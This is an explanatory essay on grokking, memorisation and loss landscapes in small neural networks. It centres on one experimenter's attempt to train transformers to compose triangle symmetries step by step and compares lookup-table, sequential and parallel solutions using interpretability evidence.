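# Grokking and the loss landscape: why networks memorise first and when they settle on an algorithm

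## Grokking, memorisation and loss landscapes: the basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. A network can reach that point by storing the answers or by learning the rule that produces them. Both give the same outputs on the training examples, so the difference shows only on new inputs.

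In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but fails on all others, then begins to answer the others correctly after much more training on the same examples. Researchers have observed this mainly in small networks trained on simple mathematical tasks. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely. Explanations of grokking often use the loss landscape, a geometrical picture in which every possible setting of the network's weights is a point and the network's error at that setting is the point's height.

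### How a network trains

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on its training examples. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, write it in the usual form, as an average over m examples:

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ for one input, yᵢ for its correct answer and ℓ for the error on that example. When there is a fixed list of possible answers, the network gives each one a probability, and ℓ is usually minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The loss on an example is about 0.01 if the network gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 if it gives it 1%. Accuracy is a cruder measure because it counts only whether the correct answer got the highest probability.

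Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, a step usually uses a random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent. Adam, a popular variant, also adapts the step size for each weight.

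Weight decay also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it up. Training therefore balances fitting the data against keeping the weights small. This trade-off was visible in one of the small networks trained for *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023). Its training loss rose slightly just before it generalised, because the benefit of smaller weights outweighed the extra error.

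Because a low training loss cannot show whether a network has learned a rule, experimenters keep some examples out of training and test the network on them. These are the held-out examples, which many papers call the test set or validation set. A network generalises if it does well on the held-out examples, and has overfitted if it does well only on its training examples.

Many grokking experiments use a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a row of symbols, called tokens, and keeps a list of numbers at each position. Each layer updates these lists and passes them to the next layer. Within a layer, an operation called attention first brings in information from other positions, and then a small sub-network processes each position separately. In the transformers used for language models, each position can receive information only from itself and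 earlier positions. Attention can read only what previous layers have produced, so a result computed at one position in layer 2 is not available to other positions until layer 3. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the network can carry out when each step needs the result of the last.

### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to complete tables of operations such as modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. The table has a row for each first number, a column for each second number, and the answer in each cell. The researchers trained the network on some of the cells and tested it on the rest, which they compared to solving a Sudoku puzzle. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol.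 Nothing in the input indicated that 8 follows 7, so the network could learn about 8 only from the equations in which it appeared.

Their best-known run used division modulo 97. The full table has 9,312 cells (97 times 96, since division by zero is excluded), and a random half of them formed the training set. The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level, about a thousand times as many as training accuracy needed. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. An engineer who followed the common practice of stopping when the held-out loss starts to rise would have ended this run long before held-out accuracy improved.

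To show how late generalisation can begin, Power and colleagues used no weight decay in this run and allowed ten times their normal number of steps. Most of their other experiments used weight decay, which more than halved the data the network needed to generalise compared with most other changes they tried. The delay also varied with the share of the table in the training set, and on larger shares the two accuracy curves rose almost together. Some operations showed no late switch. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

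Since then, people have applied the word to many other learning curves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, reserves it for a large delay between fitting and generalising and warns against applying it to every late improvement. The narrow sense is more useful because a large delay needs an explanation that a slow, steady improvement does not.

Even in the narrow sense, grokking depends on the settings. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the toy task of deciding whether the first three of thirty binary digits contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised. With more, they memorised first and generalised later. With more still, training and test loss fell together, without the delay, and with the most weight decay the networks learned nothing. Grokking also depends on chance. Ootani (2026),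 in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, reports that changing only the floating-point environment (how the computer rounds its arithmetic) reversed the outcome for 16–19% of random starting points, while the overall rate of grokking stayed statistically the same. Whether a single run groks is therefore weak evidence.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic tables. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) cites work that induced it on non-algorithmic data, and Pearce and colleagues mention cases with images and text, each within certain ranges of settings. What determines the length of the delay is still an open question. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) starts from this question and derives a delay in a simple solvable model without weight decay. The best-known run of 2022 had no weight decay either, so weight decay can hardly be necessary for grokking, though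 it helps.

### The loss landscape

For a network with only two weights, the loss landscape is like a map where each point is a pair of weight values and the height of the ground is the loss. Gradient descent starts somewhere, usually at random, and moves downhill. A real network has the same kind of landscape in many more dimensions, around 400,000 for the transformer in the division experiment. The heights depend only on the training examples, not the held-out ones, so adding training examples changes the landscape.

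A basin is a region of weight settings from which training leads to the same set of low-loss settings. A low point is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if changes of the same size raise it a lot.

A barrier is a region of higher loss between two weight settings. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) defines it using the straight line between settings θ and θ′, which consists of the mixtures (1 − α)θ + αθ′ with α between 0 and 1. There is a barrier if the loss somewhere on that line exceeds the loss at both ends.

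These terms bring to mind valleys with hills between them, as do published plots of loss landscapes, but the plots need careful reading. To draw one, Li and colleagues start from a trained network, choose two directions in weight space and compute the loss over the plane they span. For a network of 400,000 weights, the plot leaves out the other 399,998 dimensions.

A plot on a randomly chosen plane shows almost none of the network's movement during training, because two random directions in so large a space are almost exactly at right angles (the formula that Li and colleagues cite gives a typical cosine of about 0.001 for 400,000 dimensions). A plot can also look like a smooth bowl when the full surface bends downwards in some direction outside the plotted plane. Li and colleagues checked their image classifiers for this and found little hidden downward curvature in the bowl-shaped regions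 they had plotted, but that doesn't establish the same for other networks.

Apparent sharpness can also mislead. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the function unchanged. But a change of fixed size then disturbs the shrunken layer far more, so the same network looks sharper. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared image classifiers trained on small and large batches. The small-batch solution looked flatter without weight decay and sharper with it, though it generalised better in both cases. They traced the reversal to the sizes of the weights and proposed a rescaling to correct for them.

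A barrier in a plot of the loss landscape may have a low-loss path around it. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) reproduces a plot for a 164-layer image classifier in which barriers separate three solutions, next to a plot of another plane in which a simple low-loss path joins two of them. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) reports that such a path can consist of as few as two straight segments. It also constructs a two-layer network in which no low-loss path joins some of the solutions, so solutions are often connected but not always. Training may therefore be able to get from a memorising network to a generalising one even if there is a barrier on the straight line between them, and it may fail to find a low-loss path that does exist.

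### Why the training data do not settle the solution

Here is the table for addition modulo 5 with three cells withheld:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Most people would fill in 3, 2 and 0 from top to bottom. But each gap could hold any of five numbers, so 125 complete tables agree with the 22 visible cells, and only one of them is addition. The training loss depends only on the visible cells, so a network that computes any of the 125 tables can bring it close to zero. The division experiment had 4,656 withheld cells, each with 97 possible answers.

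A memorising solution is a setting of the weights that reproduces the training cells without computing the rule behind them, so its answers for the held-out cells are arbitrary. An algorithmic solution computes the rule and gets the held-out cells right. For modular addition, Pearce and colleagues found one that in effect places the numbers around a circle. Many weight settings can compute the same table, as rescaling two layers shows. The low-loss region of the landscape therefore contains many solutions of both kinds, with nearly the same training loss.

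Sometimes the training cells do not contain enough information for any method to succeed. Ootani worked with addition tables over ten digits and withheld whole rows. One can prove that the cells of a withheld row are unrecoverable relative to a stated class of candidate rules, and so compute the highest expected accuracy of any predictor. This ceiling on the test cells was 71% with one row withheld and 14% with three. None of the 144 runs, which used networks of 12,000 to 50 million weights, beat its ceiling by a statistically significant margin. When a network fails to generalise, one should therefore first check whether its training examples contained enough information.

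In larger networks trained on natural data, too, a perfect fit to the training set doesn't show that the network has learned a rule. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that image classifiers can fit a training set perfectly even after all its labels are replaced with random ones. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas made the same point with correct labels by training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from two different starts. From random weights, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 84.8% on the test images. From weights that had first learned random labels for the same photographs, it again reached 100% in training but only 56.0% on the test. The gap in test accuracy shrank to about half a percentage point when they added a penalty on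 large weights and trained on randomly cropped and flipped images.

The amount of training data also affects which solutions gradient descent finds. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained classifiers of handwritten digits on all of a dataset, a tenth of it and a hundredth of it. All three fit the smallest training set, and the two trained on more data did better on new digits. The loss landscape for the smallest set therefore contained good solutions, but gradient descent on that set alone never found any as good as those two.

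So something other than fit to the training data must determine which solution the network learns. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a very flexible network can generalise well as long as it has a soft preference for simpler solutions among those that fit. Grokking complicates a simple version of that view, because the preference, if it exists, can take a million training steps to show.

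Brendan Long's *training a transformer to compose one step per layer* (2026) describes transformers trained on a rule with several steps. They memorised under ordinary training but kept a step-by-step algorithm once a different kind of training had led them to it. Long suspected that the loss landscape makes memorisation easier, called the algorithm a stable basin, and guessed that enough data would lead a network to it without the different training. These ideas raise three questions that need separate evidence: why memorisation comes first, what makes an algorithmic solution stable once a network has it, and whether more data leads a network to the algorithm.

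## The experiment that raised the question

Long wanted to compare how two kinds of transformer represent a step-by-step calculation internally. He needed networks that really do calculate step by step, and training them was so hard that he wrote a separate post about it. He published the post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, on 26 April 2026, and warned that everything in it was very sensitive to the choice of task and architecture. He ruled out training on ordinary text from the start because he had neither the money nor the patience to train at the scale of a large language model.

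### The plus-and-minus chain

Long first borrowed a task called LEGO, short for Learning Equality and Group Operations. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, had trained transformers on shuffled lists of clauses like these:

p = +1; s = −r; q = −p; r = +q

The network has to give the value of each variable. A person would start with p, look for the clause that uses it, find that q is −1, and then work out r (−1) and s (+1). This algorithm is sequential because it combines the inputs one at a time, with each step using the result of the last.

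A quicker way to get s is to count the minus signs. The variable s appears only once, while the others appear twice, so it is the last in the chain. The list contains two minus signs, an even number, so s must be +1. An odd number would make it −1. The order of the signs doesn't matter, so a network can count them all at once without following the chain.

Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this shortcut in chains of twelve clauses. They used BERT, a twelve-layer transformer in which every position can receive information from every other, and ALBERT, a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. Starting from random weights, both networks learned the last variable before almost all the others, which is hard to explain if they were working along the chain. The researchers suggested that the networks were counting minus signs, but they inferred this from the order of learning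 and did not trace the count inside the network. Later in training, accuracy on the last variable fell and then rose again with the rest, so the networks seem to have stopped using the shortcut once they had to get the whole chain right.

The shortcut temporarily reduced the networks' accuracy on some variables. In one experiment, the researchers gave the networks the correct values of only the first five variables during training, then tested them on all twelve. When the researchers added the correct value of the last variable to the training, BERT did worse on the sixth variable and ALBERT on the seventh, although both had strictly more information. Counting minus signs also gives the wrong answer if a clause appears twice. In "p = +1; q = −p; q = −p", the two minus signs would imply that q is +1, but q is −1.

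Long adapted the task for a transformer that reads from left to right, and he asked it for one variable at the end. His network learned the task very quickly, but it did so by counting minus signs, and in practice one layer was enough. He dropped the task because he wanted a network that performs one step per layer.

### Composing the symmetries of a triangle

As a replacement, he used another idea from the LEGO paper, a chain in which the order of the operations matters. An equilateral triangle has six symmetries, or movements that leave it looking the same: doing nothing, turning it by 120° or 240°, and flipping it over any one of three axes. Mathematicians call this set D3. Doing any two of these movements in a row has the same effect as doing one of the six, so one can write out a complete table of results. In the table below, r0 is doing nothing, r1 and r2 are the turns, and s0, s1 and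 s2 are the flips. These labels are standard and match the example in Long's post.

| · | r0 | r1 | r2 | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r0** | r0 | r1 | r2 | s0 | s1 | s2 |
| **r1** | r1 | r2 | r0 | s1 | s2 | s0 |
| **r2** | r2 | r0 | r1 | s2 | s0 | s1 |
| **s0** | s0 | s2 | s1 | r0 | r2 | r1 |
| **s1** | s1 | s0 | s2 | r1 | r0 | r2 |
| **s2** | s2 | s1 | s0 | r2 | r1 | r0 |

The row gives the left-hand element and the column the right-hand one, so r1 · s0 is s1, but s0 · r1 is s2. Counting is no longer enough to find the result. An odd number of flips gives a flip and an even number gives a turn, but three candidates remain in either case.

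Long's example is r0 · r1 · s0 · s2, worked from left to right. The first two elements give r1, then r1 · s0 gives s1, and s1 · s2 gives the answer, r2. The partial results, r1 and s1, are the intermediate states. The network received the elements as separate tokens, with an operator token between each pair and a final token to prompt the answer.

A network that works step by step needs only the 36 entries of this table, which it can reuse at every step. A network could instead store one answer for each whole sequence. For the six-element sequences in Long's main tests, that takes 6⁶ = 46,656 entries. His networks were easily large enough to store that many. The two he examined most closely had eight layers and a width of 96 (the length of the list of numbers at each position). At the usual proportions, that makes roughly 900,000 weights, or about nineteen for every entry.

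Long's counts are slightly inconsistent. He describes composing six elements and also an algorithm with six steps, but composing six elements takes only five steps. If there were six compositions after a starting element, the full table would have 279,936 entries. The argument is the same in both cases, since 36 is tiny by comparison.

### What worked and how often

Long varied which predictions counted towards the loss. Full-sequence loss, the standard for language models, trains the network to predict every token from the ones before it. That includes the elements themselves, and if those are random, the network can do no better than give each of the six a probability of one in six. Answer-only loss scores only the final answer, so it doesn't constrain the network's outputs at other positions. Long thought the network could use them to record intermediate values.

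He also combined the two, training a network under answer-only loss until it reached 100% accuracy and then under full-sequence loss until it stopped improving. He added the second phase because answer-only training is unrealistic, and he hoped to learn something that applied to transformers trained in the standard way.

Long also changed the examples and the architecture. He mixed sequences of lengths one to six in the ratio 1:4:9:16:25:36, so about 40% had the full length and about 1% had length one. He took the idea from earlier work in which the proportion of multi-step examples affected whether a network grokked. He also tried weight sharing, where every layer uses the same weights, as in ALBERT.

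| Network | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Full-sequence | Always memorised, according to Long |
| Weight-shared | Full-sequence | Did not learn the sequential algorithm |
| Standard | Answer-only | Learned part of the algorithm, squeezed into the last three layers, on some seeds |
| Weight-shared | Answer-only | Usually learned the algorithm, even without the weighted mix of lengths |
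| Standard, with weighted lengths | Answer-only, then full-sequence | Learned the algorithm on some seeds; kept it in the second phase whenever the first had produced it |

Even with all the helpful changes together, the outcome for standard transformers still depended on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. The weighted mix was not enough by itself either, because one of the networks that failed to learn the algorithm under full-sequence loss had trained on it.

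Long describes his results only in words like "always" and "usually". He does not give the number of seeds, the length of the runs or the accuracy on held-out examples. GreaterWrong's *Transformers*, an index of forum posts about this type of network, lists no comments on his post and no later post by him that could fill the gaps. The number of seeds matters a good deal because, if the true success rate under full-sequence loss were 45%, five runs would still all fail about one time in twenty. The sensitivity to rounding that Ootani found is another reason to want many runs.

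The benefit of weight sharing has the most support from other work. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the first six variables of a twelve-clause plus-and-minus chain. ALBERT was also nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth variables and better than chance on the ninth, while BERT was only somewhat better than chance on the seventh. ALBERT has far fewer weights than BERT, which might have explained the difference, so they also trained a thin BERT with about as many weights as ALBERT. It failed even on chains of the length it had trained on. Accuracy varied considerably between runs, but ALBERT did better in all three that they show.

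Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, found the same contrast over four seeds. They trained both networks on chains of four clauses and tested them on chains of six. BERT reached 100% accuracy on the fourth variable but only about 50%, or chance, on the fifth and sixth, while ALBERT did much better on the longer chains. BERT could solve the four-clause chains with two layers if it had enough attention heads (separate attention operations that run side by side in a layer). ALBERT needed at least four layers, as one would expect if it resolved about one clause per layer.

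However, neither study reproduces Long's result. Redman and colleagues built their tasks from D3, but each task used only two of the six symmetries, doing nothing and one of the flips, and the order in which those two are applied makes no difference. Both groups also trained their networks on the correct value of every variable the networks were meant to learn, including those in the middle of the chain, whereas Long's learned only from the final answer.

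Good accuracy on longer chains does not prove that a network uses a step-by-step method either, so finding out what it computes requires looking inside it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some of their twelve-layer networks generalised well on chains of twenty clauses, too many to process one per layer, and concluded that these networks might have found a more compact method.

### Inside two of the networks

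Long compared two standard transformers of the same size, each with eight layers and six attention heads, trained on the weighted mix of lengths. Model A was trained first with answer-only loss and then with full-sequence loss, while model B was trained with full-sequence loss throughout. Both gave the right answer nearly 100% of the time, so Long could not tell them apart by accuracy.

His first method was the logit lens. A transformer normally turns only the output of its last layer into probabilities for the next token. *interpreting GPT* explains that applying the same conversion to an earlier layer's output also gives probabilities that make intuitive sense. Long did this at every layer and checked how much probability went to the correct intermediate state. He looked at the operator tokens, where he expected each result to appear in turn, and at the token that prompts the answer. He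 also checked the positions just before the operators but found no signal there.

The timing matters because six steps that each need the result of the one before take six successive layers. Long worked out that in an eight-layer network the first result has to be there by layer 2. Each later step then has one more layer to spare, which gives the deadlines in the last column for model A:

| Step | Layer where the result appeared | Latest possible layer |
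|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 (faintly) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 |

All six results appeared by their deadlines, mostly in order. But model A was only partly sequential. The results of steps 4 and 5 appeared in the same layer, so the network can't have computed step 5 from the result of step 4. Long's explanation is that the network used a combined table to do both steps at once. Starting from the result of step 3, such a table would need 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 entries, still far fewer than 46,656. The result of step 2 had a probability of only 26% in layer 1, against 17% by chance, so the network may have completed that step a layer later.

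In model B, none of the intermediate states rose above chance. The correct final answer began to emerge in layer 3, too early for a six-step chain that completes one step per layer. This rules out the full sequential algorithm, but it does not establish that model B had stored a lookup table, because other methods can also finish early.

The logit lens detects an intermediate state only if the network stores it in the same form as its final outputs, and model B could have used another form. Long's second test does not depend on the form. For each position, he identified the critical layer, which is the last layer at which a sequential algorithm would still need the intermediate result there. He then replaced the network's numbers at that position with zeros.

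Zeroing everything after the critical layer left both models' accuracy at about 100%. Zeroing the critical layer destroyed model A's accuracy but not model B's. So model A relied on what it held at those positions, but only until the point where a sequential algorithm would have finished with it. The exceptions were the position that Long labels 1, where model A could partly recover from the loss, and position 5, where it seemed to use a different method, which fits the combined table he had inferred from the logit lens.

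There is good evidence that model A worked mostly step by step. The comparison with model B is weaker evidence about what caused this, because it involves only one network of each kind. Model A also went through two phases of training, while model B went through one. Without the run lengths, we can't rule out that model A trained for longer.

### Long's three claims

Long suspected that something about the loss landscape makes memorisation easier, but he said he had not investigated this in detail, and he did not measure the landscape. He observed that training under full-sequence loss never led to the sequential algorithm. His suspicion also needs qualifying, because answer-only and full-sequence training count different predictions towards the loss and so have different landscapes. The networks that found the algorithm did so on the answer-only landscape.

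Long was more confident that the sequential algorithm is a stable basin, and described this as a finding. Every network that had learned the algorithm under answer-only loss still had it after the full-sequence phase, when it had also learned the correct probabilities for the other tokens. This shows at least that the algorithm is compatible with a good full-sequence loss, so an alternative existed for the networks that memorised. But Long did not test whether a network would return to the algorithm after a disturbance.

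His third claim, that a network would eventually grok the algorithm under full-sequence loss if it had enough data, is a guess that he did not test because of the time and cost. It is unclear what "enough data" would mean, since there are only 55,986 different sequences of one to six elements. A network training on random sequences will soon have seen nearly all of them, and more data will then mostly repeat them. If Long withheld none of them, he had no held-out examples that could reveal a late improvement. Testing the guess would require withholding some sequences, training model B for much longer, and checking both its accuracy on the withheld sequences and whether the intermediate states ever appear.

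## Lookup tables, step-by-step algorithms and parallel algorithms

Long described the choice in his task as either reusing a 36-entry table at every step or storing 46,656 answers. But a transformer can also work in parallel, reaching the answer in fewer layers than there are steps without storing any whole sequences. The opening of *training a transformer to compose one step per layer* names parallel algorithms, alongside lookup tables, as easier for a network to learn. But Long describes the standard networks trained under full-sequence loss only as having memorised.

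### A shortcut for the triangle

Two small numbers describe each of the six symmetries: a turn number a, which is 0, 1 or 2, and a flip bit e, which is 0 for a turn and 1 for a flip. So r2 has a = 2 and e = 0, while s2 has a = 2 and e = 1. The whole table of results then follows from one rule:

(a, e) · (a′, e′) = (a + a′ mod 3, e + e′ mod 2) if e = 0

(a, e) · (a′, e′) = (a − a′ mod 3, e + e′ mod 2) if e = 1

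*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes this structure as a position on a ring and a direction of travel. For someone walking on a circular track with three stations, an r element means walking *a* stations in the direction they are facing, and an s element means doing the same and then turning round.

To find out where the walker ends up, nobody has to follow the walk. The number of flips in the whole sequence gives the final direction. The number of flips before each element gives the direction of that part of the walk, and so decides whether its turn number counts as positive or negative:

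e = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k (mod 2)

a = Σ (−1)^(number of flips before element i) · aᵢ (mod 3)

In Long's example, r0 · r1 · s0 · s2, the turn numbers are 0, 1, 0 and 2. Only s2 has a flip before it, so its 2 counts as negative. The sum is 0 + 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which is 2 modulo 3. Two flips make the bit 0, so the answer is r2, as before. The signs account for the order. Without them, the turn numbers would add up to 3, which is 0 modulo 3, and the answer would wrongly be r0.

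Here is a sequence of six elements, as in Long's main tests:

| Element | r1 | s0 | r2 | s1 | s2 | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips before it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Signed turn number | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

The signed numbers add up to −1, or 2 modulo 3, and there are three flips, so the answer is s2. No column depends on another column's result, so a transformer can fill them all in at once. Liu and colleagues show that one layer is enough to decide whether a count is odd or even. Attention collects the total from the earlier positions, and the small sub-network at each position converts it to odd or even. A second layer could then add the signed turn numbers in the same way, so in principle two layers are enough for a sequence of any length. The sub-networks do, however, have to handle larger totals as sequences grow.

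A network that has learned only to count flips has learned part of the rule without storing any answers, and it already does better than chance. It has three candidates left instead of six, so its loss on the answer falls from ln 6 (1.79) to ln 3 (1.10), and its accuracy doubles from 17% to 33%. Networks may also tend to learn this part first. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, trained networks with one hidden layer on D3 and found that they learned the flip bit before the rest. The gap between the two stages widened as the sequences grew from two elements to five, which their theory had predicted.

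### Composing in pairs

Another parallel method works for any group. The order of the elements matters, but the placing of the brackets does not, so a network can compose neighbouring pairs at the same time and then compose the results. For the sequence in the table above, it would go like this:

| Layer | Compositions |
|---|---|
| 1 | r1 · s0 = s1, r2 · s1 = s0, s2 · r1 = s1 |
| 2 | s1 · s0 = r1 (the third result waits) |
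| 3 | r1 · s1 = s2 |

The network makes five compositions, the same number as the step-by-step method, and uses the same 36-entry table for all of them. But it needs three layers instead of five. Three layers would also be enough for eight elements, and each further doubling of the length adds one layer.

The methods differ in how they trade depth against storage:

| Method | Layers for six elements | Layers for k elements | What the network stores |
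|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 in principle | 1 in principle | 6ᵏ answers (46,656 for six elements) |
| Step by step | 5 | k − 1 | 36 table entries |
| Pairing | 3 | log₂ k, rounded up | 36 table entries |
| Signed sum | 2 in principle | 2 in principle | How to reduce totals modulo 2 and modulo 3 |

A network can also mix these methods, memorising some parts of a calculation and working out others. Liu and colleagues point out that each layer could process a block of several elements at once, though this requires a larger table. With six elements, a network could look up each half in a table of 216 triples and then compose the two results. The combined table that Long inferred in model A is a mixture of this sort.

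### What depth saves

Marchetti and colleagues worked out what a network with one hidden layer would need in order to compose k elements exactly. By their general formula, the following number of hidden units is sufficient for D3:

(k + 1) · 2ᵏ · (1 + 2ᵏ⁺¹)

The 1 in the last bracket comes from the flip bit, and 2ᵏ⁺¹ comes from the rest of the structure. The formula gives 108 units for two elements and 57,792 for six, and the figure for six is more than the number of possible sequences. A more efficient design could lower these figures, but Marchetti and colleagues show that the exponential factor 2ᵏ is unavoidable in general. They trained 2,205 networks on modular addition with two to six numbers, and the width at which training succeeded roughly followed their formula for that task.

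Depth removes the exponential growth because a network can reuse the solution for two elements. A recurrent network, which reads one element at a time and updates a stored state, can compose k elements in k steps with the same width at every length. A deep network without recurrence can compose them in about log₂ k layers by combining them in pairs. Marchetti and colleagues proved this by constructing suitable weights, which does not establish that training will find them. They found partial evidence, on a different group, that trained recurrent networks have a similar internal structure. Their networks have no attention, so the exact widths do not apply to Long's transformers.

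Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can always track a system with finitely many states using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), fewer layers are enough only if the successive updates combine into a simpler function that a single layer can compute, such as the signed sum for D3.

According to Liu and colleagues, a fixed number of layers is enough whenever the group is solvable, which roughly means that it can be built from counters like those modulo 2 and modulo 3. D3 is solvable even though the order in which its elements are multiplied matters. The smallest non-solvable group has 60 elements. For non-solvable groups and long enough sequences, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can do the task, unless a widely held conjecture about the power of shallow circuits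 is false. Long could have used such a group to make fixed-depth shortcuts harder, but the network could still have used pairing, and sequences of six elements may be too short for the theoretical limit to matter.

### What trained transformers do

Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds parallel solutions. They trained transformers with one to sixteen layers on 19 tasks, using random sequences of 100 elements. Each network was trained on at most about a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so it could not have memorised them all. In the triangle task, each input was either a turn by one station or a flip, and the network had to output the correct state after every input.

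The best of 20 three-layer networks reached 47% accuracy on new sequences, and the best five-layer network reached 100%. The median run needed seven layers to reach 100%, whereas a step-by-step solution would have needed about a hundred layers. Combining elements strictly in pairs takes seven layers, so the successful five-layer networks must have combined more than two elements at a time in at least one layer. Liu and colleagues did not trace how they did this. The best two-layer network reached only 27%, so training did not find the two-layer solution that exists in theory.

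Parallel solutions can also contain small memorised parts. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether a sequence held an odd number of 1s, accuracy fell on longer sequences and on those with unusually many or few 1s. They suggest that the networks counted the 1s correctly but had learned which totals were odd only for totals that were common in training. Other transformers, whose attention favoured recent positions, kept perfect accuracy after being trained to write out each intermediate state.

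*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines the internal workings of networks trained on a similar task, tracking the order of three or five objects through a sequence of rearrangements. With three objects, this is the same as the triangle task, because each symmetry rearranges the triangle's three corners. Most of the experiments used Pythia, a language model with 160 million weights, already trained on ordinary text. The researchers trained it further on sequences of 100 rearrangements, with the correct order given after each rearrangement.

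Li and colleagues found two mechanisms. Some networks composed neighbouring stretches in a tree, as in the pairing method. Others computed the flip bit in the early layers and then used a similar tree to compute the rest of the answer. The researchers found no evidence of a step-by-step algorithm or of a fully parallel one like the signed sum, though the latter would have been possible for three objects.

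To tell the mechanisms apart, they used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal numbers. In both groups, each further layer let the probes read the correct state for much longer sequences, which is what a tree would produce. In the flip-first networks, probes could read the flip bit from around the second layer, regardless of sequence length. At that point, a probe for the full state gave the right answer a probability of about one third, as expected with three candidates left.

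A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also swapped internal numbers between inputs. They changed the first element of a sequence and ran the network on the altered version. At one layer, they copied in the numbers from the original run for every position up to a chosen point, then checked whether the original answer came back. In deeper layers they had to copy a much longer stretch to restore the answer, again as expected for a tree. In the flip-first networks, copying after the early layers could no longer restore the original flip bit but could still restore some of the remaining information.

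The third sign was in the attention heads. The flip-first networks for three objects had a head that favoured odd rearrangements, the equivalent of flips, at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the pairing networks did so at more than about 3% of lengths.

The pairing networks generally coped better with longer sequences. In the flip-first networks, the flip bit stayed accurate at lengths where the full answer did not. But when Li and colleagues increased the length gradually in five runs, all five networks handled 25 elements perfectly, and the two groups differed only at 50. Accuracy on Long's six-element sequences would therefore be unlikely to distinguish them.

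Sometimes the order of the training examples alone decided which mechanism a network learned, and earlier training could also decide it. Networks that first learned to predict the flip bit became flip-first networks, while those that first learned to predict the next token in sequences with statistical patterns became pairing networks. Training first on unpredictable random sequences did not change the proportion of networks that learned each mechanism. Long's full-sequence loss includes the same kind of unpredictable tokens, but he trained on them together with the answer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

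### Model B again

These experiments make it plausible that model B, the network Long trained with full-sequence loss throughout, had a parallel algorithm, but they don't establish that it did. Both studies used sequences far too long to memorise and gave the networks the correct intermediate states, whereas Long's network could have stored the whole table and had to learn from the final answer.

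Model B's answer begins to emerge in layer 3, the depth required for pairing with six elements, but a signed sum or a lookup table could also produce an answer by then. The absence of visible intermediate states is some evidence against the parallel methods. In the example above, pairing produces r1 · s0, which is also the first result in the step-by-step method. If the running flip bit had been present in the form of the network's outputs, Long's logit lens should have given the correct state a probability of one third instead of one sixth. Long saw neither r1 · s0 nor the higher probability. But full-sequence loss trains the outputs at those positions to predict the next token, so model B may have stored its partial results in another form.

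Zeroing the critical layers does not settle the question either, because for the later steps those layers lie well beyond layer 3. By that depth, both a parallel algorithm and a lookup table would already have finished with most of those positions.

Model B is probably too small for the simplest kind of lookup table, which has one hidden unit for each of the 46,656 sequences. At the usual proportions, its sub-networks have 384 hidden units in each of eight layers, or 3,072 in all. It could still spread a table across its weights, or use a mixture that includes smaller tables.

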